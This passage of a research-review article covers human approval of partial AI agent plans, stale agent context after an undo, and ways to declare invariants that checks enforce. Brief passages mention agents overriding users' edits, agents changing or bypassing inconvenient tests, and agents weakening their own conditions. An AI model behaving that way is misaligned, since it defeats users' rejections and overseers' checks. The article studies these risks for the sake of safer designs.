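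LangChain can collect decisions in batched or per-call mode. In batched mode, the person decides on all the calls from one model turn before any of them runs. In per-call mode, each call runs as soon as the person approves it. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents, but batched mode seems safer for partial acceptance, because software could check the accepted calls together before any of them runs. In per-call mode, the agent might book B while the organiser is still thinking about A. However, batched mode helps only with calls from the same turn, and a longer plan will usually take several turns.

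Some settings can override a rejection. A developer can write a rule that decides which calls need a review, and LangChain applies it again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires a review, the call runs even if the person has rejected it. For example, if the rule depends on something changeable, such as the remaining budget, the agent could make a booking that the person refused.

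### Whether people improve plans by editing them

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 online participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulator. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. About half the participants could add, delete, reword or split steps before the agent carried out the plan, and the others had to use the plan as it was. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

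The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. The last column gives the average ratings for the two groups that could edit the plan, one with control over the individual actions and one without. These averages include participants who left the plan unchanged.

| Task | Original plan | Original rating | Rating after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
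| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing made all three correct plans worse on average. Of the three flawed plans, it improved one, made another worse, and had no clear effect on the third. For the alarms, 95% and 89% of results were correct in the groups that could not edit, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

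The plan that improved had put two currency transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction. Splitting the step solved this, but few participants did so. With editing, only 10% and 13% of the results were correct, compared with none without it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because a plan that starts with the highest rating can only stay the same or get worse. Many of the edits also didn't involve rejecting steps. Deleting was the most common of the three button actions (394 of 703 uses), but He and colleagues do not report its effect separately.

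Participants who could not edit the plans were asked whether they trusted each one to give a correct outcome. On average, about 87% trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the correct ones. They apparently could not tell the two apart, perhaps because the flawed plans were just as neatly organised and covered most of what the task required.

Approving individual actions helped in one task, where the agent often picked a trip that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. But taking part in planning and execution increased participants' workload and lowered their confidence.

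More experienced users may have trouble too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 of them about ways agents can depart from a user's expectations. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. The study collected opinions and didn't test what people notice, but the answers suggest that an organiser may start checking the latest email only after some attendees have gone to the wrong venue.

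### How much of an agent's work people keep

Developers often keep only part of what a coding agent writes. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the developers' Git commits. The developers deleted 29.8%, and they or the agents overwrote the rest.

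A larger share of the agents' code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code (65.0%) than in those where the agent and developer both contributed (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues note that the code could have been better or the developers could have checked it less carefully. The percentages are based on lines of code, so they do not show whether a developer deleted an entire feature or one hunk of a larger change, or whether the remaining code worked.

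These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, January 2026) seems at first to show that people change agents' work less often. The study covered 9,427 completed *pull requests* (proposed sets of code changes that a project can review before merging) from coding agents. Developers accepted about 72% of them. Core developers, the most active fifth or so, modified 28.3% of the requests they accepted, and peripheral developers modified 23.5%.

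"Modified" here means that a developer added at least one Git commit after the agent's first submission. This is a poor measure of selective rejection, for several reasons:

- The extra commit may add something, such as documentation or a missing test, and reject nothing.
- If a developer tells the agent to remove a change and the agent does so, the request counts as unmodified.
- Developers may have discarded some edits before the agent submitted the request.
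- The percentages leave out requests that developers rejected entirely.

In one case, a core developer added 19 commits to an agent's eight and reverted one of the agent's. This selective rejection counts the same as a request where someone only corrected the formatting. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the percentages come from 1,653 modified requests but the paper's description of its method gives 4,339.

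In the study, peripheral developers merged 19.1% of agents' pull requests without running any automated checks, and core developers merged 11.2% that way. A check on the accepted parts of a plan can't help if people skip it, so an approval screen should probably run it by default.

### When a person changes the agent's workspace

After a partial acceptance, the agent has to continue from a state that differs from the one it planned for. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by giving nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the important part of the code, a simulated user changed a few lines there and sent a message about the change, up to three times per task. The changes looked plausible but conflicted with the task.

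The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. On a small set of longer tasks, though, the two strongest models lost 8 and 10 points.

Tan and colleagues used control experiments to find the cause:

- When the user made a small helpful change, the average success rate of seven models fell by only 0.1 points.
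- When the user sent messages without changing the code, the effect on four models ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 3.
- When the user changed the code without a message, the same four models lost between 1 and 9.5 points. Adding the message helped one of them slightly and made the other three slightly worse.

So the interruption did little harm by itself, and telling the agents about a conflicting change did not reliably help them deal with it. In 63.3% of the failures the researchers examined, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end.

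A high score on SWE-Touch does not show that an agent respects a user's rejections, because the agents had to override the user to succeed. In a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit in 90% of runs. That was correct for these tasks, but an agent that behaves the same way elsewhere might restore a change that a programmer had deliberately undone.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of change on newer models. They saved an agent's work partway through a coding task and continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change that mattered to the task. Across 120 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of undisturbed runs and 25% of changed ones. All 17 systems did worse after a change. Runs that solved the task still counted as failures if the agent destroyed someone else's valid work or relied on outdated information.

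Agents did fairly well when a user edited the code. Kimi-K3 scored 63.5% on these scenarios and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.8%, on a measure that usually required success both with and without the change. But all 17 systems scored zero when the agent had to replace evidence about an earlier state with current evidence. An agent faces much the same situation after someone undoes one of its edits.

One run involved a late cancellation, much like the organiser changing their mind after B was booked. GPT-5.6 Sol compensated for an effect that had already happened, but it failed the check for preserving valid work in the files. So an agent can repair the operation a person objected to and still damage the ones they wanted to keep.

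### How a rejected operation survives as a false belief

A language model does not see bookings or files directly. It works from its *context*, the text that contains the user's request, its own earlier messages and the replies from its tools. A rejected operation can survive there as follows:

1. The agent changes the calendar to B, and the calendar tool replies that the change succeeded.
2. The organiser undoes the change on the approval screen.
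3. The reply stays in the context, and nothing after it mentions the undo.
4. The organiser asks for a reminder to the attendees, and the agent writes that the workshop is at B.

The reply was true when the tool sent it, so nothing in the record looks wrong. VS Code's Undo could cause this problem because it changes the file but not the conversation.

A developer who uses the wrong command can also make the agent treat a refused action as completed. LangChain lets people approve, edit or reject an action, and it also offers a "respond" option for tools that ask the person a question. This option passes the person's answer to the agent as a successful result. LangChain warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the agent would receive "no, leave the catering" as the output of a completed order.

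Deleting the conversation can cause the opposite mistake. VS Code can restore an earlier *checkpoint*, which resets the affected files and removes the later messages. Microsoft warns that this does not reverse deployments or other external effects. If the agent had booked B after the checkpoint, the booking would still exist, but the agent would have no record of it and might book B again. In the database experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a false report of failure often led to this kind of duplicate.

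In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether agents have the facts right. They split puzzle games between two agents, a planner that set intermediate goals and an actor that made the moves. Both agents reported what they saw in the same fixed format, so software could find contradictions. In 85% of the failed games the researchers analysed, the two agents disagreed about the state of the game at least once.

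The researchers then gave both agents correct information taken from the game. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as actor, the mismatch rate fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Some of this gain probably came from correcting mistakes that both agents shared, not from making them agree.

Another of their tests resembles a plan with a rejected step. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol, as the actor, goals that it could not reach from the current state. It handed control back to the planner in only 0.4% of cases, but in 94.5% when it also received the relevant facts. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. This suggests that an agent may keep trying to carry out operations that depend on a rejected one unless someone tells it what is now missing.

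These were visual puzzles, and no person rejected anything. Many of the disagreements came from misreading screenshots. When GPT-5.6-sol played both roles, replacing the screenshots with text cut its mismatch rate from 41.6% to 2.5%. Bookings and files are mostly text, so agents may misread them less often. But reading ability doesn't help an agent that relies on an old reply instead of checking the current state.

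### What a rejection message should contain

No published experiments seem to compare rejection messages. The closest evidence suggests that simply telling an agent about a change is not enough. Huang and colleagues first told five systems that something had changed, then also let them read the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised scores by 6.0 to 8.7 points, and removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems. The final scores were still only 10.9% to 17.5%.

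A useful message would cover

- which operation the person rejected, and whether it never ran or ran before someone undid it;
- the current state of whatever the operation would have changed;
- which other operations took effect;
- which remaining operations depended on the rejected one; and
- why the person refused, and whether the agent may try to reach the same goal in another way.

The last item matters because agents often look for alternatives. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, Claude reads a message sent with each refusal and may then change its approach. A cheaper caterer might be welcome if the organiser rejected the first one because of the price, but not if attendees are bringing their own lunch.

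Suppose operations 1 to 3 have run and the organiser then declines to cancel A. The agent could receive this message:

> The organiser rejected operation 4 and it did not run, so A is still booked for €5,000. Operations 1 to 3 took effect, so B is booked for €6,000, and the calendar and the latest email name B. Spending is €11,000, €500 over the limit. The organiser wants to keep A as a backup. Do not cancel either venue or order anything else until the organiser decides how to resolve this.

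Software can write most of this from its own records, but the organiser has to supply the reason. Many people will leave an optional text box empty, and the agent should then ask for the reason before it tries an alternative.

The system can also check whether the agent has understood. Li and colleagues had their two agents discuss any contradictions between their reports before continuing, without giving them the correct answer. This raised the same pair's success rate on one set of puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%. After a rejection, the system could ask the agent which bookings exist and compare its answer with the actual bookings.

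The facts in the message can also go out of date. In another SWE-Shift run, the agent regained access to current information, then edited the code without consulting that information again, so it had no fresh evidence for its final version. If the organiser takes until Friday to decide about A, the agent should check both bookings again before acting.

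## Comparing the ways to declare what must stay true

A rejection message can list the operations that depended on the rejected one only if someone has declared those dependencies. An approval screen also needs declarations to detect an unsafe choice. The table compares six forms these declarations can take.

| Form | What it can express | What it misses | When software checks it | Cost of checking | If a declaration is missing or wrong |
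|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-plan boundary | All the operations belong together | Which parts a person could safely drop | Once, before commit | One check, plus the cost of holding effects back | Too narrow a boundary separates related operations, and too wide a one ties unrelated ones together |
| Atomic groups | Some operations need each other | One-way needs and totals | When the person chooses | Almost none | A missing member lets the group split, and an extra one removes a choice |
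| Dependency arrows | One operation needs another | Alternatives, exclusions and totals | When the person chooses | Proportional to the number of operations and arrows | A missing arrow allows an unsafe set without warning, and a false one forces people to accept extras |
| Ordering and co-existence rules | Needs, exclusions and the order of steps | Totals | When the person chooses, and again as steps run | One pass over the steps, but exclusions can make corrections slow to find | As with arrows, and a wrong order can block a good plan |
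| Conditions before and after each step | Whether a step can run and what it has achieved | Problems that a later step will fix | Before and after each step | One query per condition | A missing condition lets a step run in the wrong state, and a wrong one can stop the whole plan |
| Conditions on the final state | Anything software can test in the data, including totals | Harm along the way, such as fees | On a copy or prediction, before commit | The copy and one query per condition, with many more to find repairs | A missing condition approves a bad state, and a wrong one can refuse every good state |

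Checking is fast when ordinary software can do it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that tests each tool call against fixed rules in microseconds. When they had a language model read the conversation before each change, runs took 74% longer on average. Some conditions need a language model to check them. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposed that method, points out that company rules can depend on what the agent and the customer have said to each other.

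Holding effects back takes longer than testing a rule. In the tests of Cordon by Chen and colleagues, managing the transaction took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approvals.

### When the organiser rejects only "cancel A"

A declaration can fail by allowing an unsafe subset of the plan or by refusing a safe one. The next table shows the number of mistakes of each kind for the workshop plan, where 6 of the 64 subsets are safe. It also shows what happens when the organiser accepts everything except the cancellation of A, a choice that would bring the bill to €15,300.

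The group in the table contains the first four operations, and the arrows are those in the first list given for the workshop. The ordering rules express the same requirements as the arrows. The step conditions require a booking at B to exist before the calendar change and the catering. They also require the calendar to name B before the email and the cancellation of A.

| Form | Unsafe sets allowed | Safe sets refused | Rejecting only "cancel A" | Correction offered |
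|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-plan boundary | 0 | 4 | Refuses | Accept everything or nothing |
| Atomic group | 2 | 0 | Refuses | Restore the cancellation, or drop the rest of the group |
| Dependency arrows | 8 | 0 | Allows | None |
| Ordering and co-existence rules | 8 | 0 | Allows | None |
| Step conditions, without the budget | 16 | 0 | Allows | None |
| Step conditions, with the budget | 0 | 4 | Refuses | Hire the projector only |
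| Final-state conditions | 0 | 0 | Refuses | Restore the cancellation (€10,300), or hire the projector only (€5,800) |

The group's second correction is unsafe because, if the organiser drops the rest of the group, the catering remains and goes to B, where nobody has booked a room. An approval screen therefore has to check its own suggestions as well as the person's choices.

If the step conditions leave out the budget, they can't require the email that should follow the calendar change, because no single step is wrong when it runs. Adding the budget blocks even the full plan, because the agent can't book B until the refund from A arrives, and it can't cancel A until B is booked and in the calendar.

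Yu and colleagues found a similar deadlock in rules that a language model had extracted from a written policy. The policy required a customer-service agent to authenticate the user before taking any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, until the user was authenticated.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, look for dead ends before the agent runs anything. Their system has the agent write its plan in a simple formal language, then uses a proof tool to check three things:

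- every call meets its conditions;
- the plan can't get stuck; and
- every possible path follows the rules, including rules about what must happen later.

A monitor with access to only the next call can't do the last of these. When the agent books B, the monitor has no information about whether the organiser will agree to cancel A. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, still listed checking whole plans against the user's goal as an open problem.

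On 207 tasks, agents using Soteria broke none of the declared rules and succeeded on average 1.7 times as often as with the best alternative. But people had first gone through the policies clause by clause and corrected the rules, so this result doesn't show how well Soteria would work with unreviewed rules.

### Which mistake is worse

Wrongly refusing a safe choice annoys the organiser, who can then object, but wrongly allowing an unsafe one may go unnoticed until attendees arrive at the wrong venue.

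Experiments with coding agents suggest that missing a real fault does more harm than raising a false alarm. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. When Cuadron and Gupta told two of the models that one in ten of their correct answers, chosen at random, was wrong, the share of completed sequences fell by at most 2 percentage points. The code still worked after about 98% of these needless repairs.

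Unlike an agent, though, a person gets tired of false alarms. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a study of independent testing, reports that the raw results of one set of tests would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Fixing a fault in the study's own test software still left 8 blocked. Anyone using such a check would soon learn to override it.

A single rule can also block both serious harm and legitimate work. One of Yu and colleagues' rules lets an agent pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before. It blocked payments to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a real bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

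The right balance between asking and proceeding depends on how easily someone can reverse the operation. If the software is unsure whether sending an email or cancelling something is safe, it should stop and ask. If it is unsure about booking a projector with free cancellation, it could go ahead and mention the doubt.

### Who should write the declarations

Developers are best placed to write rules that apply to many plans, such as the rule that the latest email must match the calendar. The sample declaration for a travel-booking agent in *The Missing Layer* (2026) keeps a session's total charges within the user's budget and requires confirmation before payments. The budget limit would not prevent the problem in the workshop. The organiser booked A before the session began, so the session's charges come to €10,300 whether or not A is cancelled.

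Many companies already have written policies, and language models can help turn them into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that model-written rules covered substantially more of the original text than earlier hand-coded ones. However, *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous text can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and that a simple rule language may be unable to express constraints on timing.

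The person approving the plan may know something nobody else does, such as one attendee's need for step-free access. They probably won't write this as a formal condition, but they can answer a question about it. Sion and April propose that an agent draft a list of what must be true, mark anything unclear as an open question, and have a person approve the list before work starts. They did not test this list, but in their experiment a tester working only from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. It noticed some ambiguities that the researchers had planted and that the agent writing the program never mentioned.

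The agent that made the plan can declare what must stay true, since it has the most detailed information about the plan. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a plan list the invariants it should preserve, the commands that will check them, and its rollback points. This takes almost no extra work, but the agent is then judging its own work.

Software can also infer conditions from existing material. A database schema shows which values must be unique and which records must refer to others. Past runs can show regularities, but these aren't necessarily rules. If no workshop has ever changed venue, software might infer that venues never change and refuse the whole plan.

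*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects. Language models wrote conditions from descriptions of the code, and these conditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, a tool that infers conditions from program runs.

Past runs may be more useful for testing rules than for writing them. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules on recorded runs of an agent that had worked without them. In runs where the agent had completed its task, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool. The rule was clearly wrong for that tool, and they learned this without a person reviewing it.

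### How accurately language models write conditions

In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They asked five models to write postconditions, which are conditions that must hold after a piece of code has run, for 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. They considered a set of postconditions correct if it never failed on the working code, and complete if it also failed on every faulty version. An incorrect set would reject good results, while a correct but incomplete set would allow some bad ones.

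| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, any of five attempts | Complete, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 82% | 29% |

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 of the incorrect sets. In 54%, the model had misused the specification language, and in 34% it had required behaviour that neither the code nor its description supported. Giving Claude a short guide to the language raised its share of correct sets from 63% to 81%, but its share of complete sets, those with no missing conditions, rose only from 21% to 28%.

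Conditions on how a whole system changes over time are harder still to write correctly. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models describe systems in TLA+, a formal language for specifying such behavior. The best model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when told which names to use. Some specifications passed only because they described a system in which nothing happened or contained conditions that ruled nothing out. Excluding these cut the rate of correct answers from 10.0% to 1.7% on the same set of outputs.

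Rules extracted from policies are often faulty too. Yu and colleagues' system had to repair or discard 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. Most of the faults were easy to find, such as a rule that read a value its tool doesn't take. Simple checks against the tool descriptions caught all the faults of this kind that the researchers had seen.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) found that models generally write preconditions better than postconditions. This is a problem for partial acceptance, because the operations in the workshop can all run and the damage appears only in the result.

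These figures probably understate what agents can do with a plan like the workshop's, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025 and the workshop's four invariants are much simpler than most of these tasks. But all five models in Zhang and Zhai's study wrote far more correct sets than complete ones, so newer models may still leave conditions out.

### When the agent writes its own conditions

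An agent that forgets to tell the attendees about a move may leave out both the email and the rule that requires it, so the plan still passes its own check. The agent also has a conflict of interest, because it can finish more easily by writing weak conditions or loosening one that blocks it.

Sion and April found evidence of the first problem but not the second. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. The researchers then planted 46 faults and compared how many of these faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

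| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85% |
| The same model, starting afresh | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, starting afresh | 85% |

The agent's programs were correct, but its tests left out some of the behaviour it had implemented. Starting afresh helped, but switching to another company's model did not. Most faults were easy enough for every set of tests to detect, so the comparison rests on about a dozen harder ones. Sion and April cite other studies in which agents changed or bypassed inconvenient tests, but they didn't see this in their own study.

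What an author reads before writing a condition can also affect it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that a model shown faulty code tended to write tests that treated the fault as intended. Similarly, a model that reads the workshop plan first may assume its omissions were deliberate. It would be better to write the conditions from the organiser's request and the company's rules before looking at the plan.

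Some evidence suggests that a checker's independence matters less than its ability. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that models had to repair after a software update. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the possible wrong repairs, and adding one unusual input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%. When models wrote the inputs, those from the strongest model worked best, and models checked their own repairs no worse than they checked other models' repairs. The researchers made this last comparison after seeing the data, on only 21 tasks. On present evidence, an organiser would do well to use the best available model in a fresh conversation, and needn't worry much about which company made it.

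Asking another agent to review the finished work is not a good substitute for written conditions. None of the ten models Cuadron and Gupta tested could reliably tell correct code from incorrect code. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) deals with the conflict of interest by fixing the conditions in a contract. A call runs only if the agent proves that the call meets those conditions. The agent can choose how to do the work but can't weaken the conditions, although the contract doesn't enforce any condition it leaves out.

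*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with deliberate faults and with scenarios written by someone else. People can run an easy version of this test on a plan by rejecting each operation in turn and checking whether that breaks a declared rule. The workshop plan needs only six checks. If rejecting the email breaks no rule, the organiser can see that one is missing without having thought of it beforehand.

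### A combined declaration for the workshop

No single form suits every part of the workshop plan, but a short combination does:

```text
group announcement:
    2  change the calendar to B
    3  email the attendees about B

announcement   requires  1  book B
4  cancel A    requires  announcement
5  catering    requires  1  book B
6  projector   requires  nothing

at the end:  total bill <= €10,500

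hold 3 until all other accepted operations succeed
```

The group and the arrows allow 14 sets, and the budget condition leaves only the six safe ones. If the limit were €11,500, the same declaration would also allow the organiser to move to B and keep A as a backup, while a group of the first four operations would still rule this out.

The table follows two rejections through the declaration. In each case, the organiser accepts the other five operations.

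| Check | Rejects the cancellation of A | Rejects the email |
|---|---|---|
| Group | No objection | Removes the calendar change |
| Arrows | No objection | Remove the cancellation of A |
| Budget | Refuses, because the bill would be €15,300 | Refuses, because B, the catering and the projector would bring the bill to €15,300 with A still booked |
| Choices offered | Restore the cancellation (€10,300), or hire the projector only (€5,800) | Restore the email (€10,300), or hire the projector only (€5,800) |

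Nothing has run yet, so neither rejection results in a cancellation fee or a misleading email. The organiser may also want something that isn't on the list. For example, if they rejected the email because they would rather phone the attendees, they need a way to replace it with a call.

The second case also shows a weakness in the declaration. If the limit were €16,000, the budget condition would hold, and lunch would go to B while the workshop stayed at A. Making the catering require the announcement, instead of just the booking, would prevent this.

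The last line of the declaration holds the email back in case something fails during the run, for instance because B is full. This also lets the agent remove any promise of lunch if the organiser rejects the catering. The organiser should approve the new version before it goes out.

Existing systems already support most of these parts separately:

- The Business Transaction Protocol supports groups. Trofimov and Novikov use the term *commit sphere* for the smallest set of effects that must become final together.
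- Soteria can express rules that one call must come before another, and it checks them both before and during the run.
- A pre-commit hook in Atomix could test the budget.
- Atomix and Cordon can both hold the email.

No system seems to combine these parts, check them again after a person has rejected some operations, and offer corrections that pass the same checks. Such a system would also need tools that supply enough information. Trofimov and Novikov note that software can test an invariant before an irreversible step only if it can learn the relevant values without causing the effect, for instance by asking B for a quotation.
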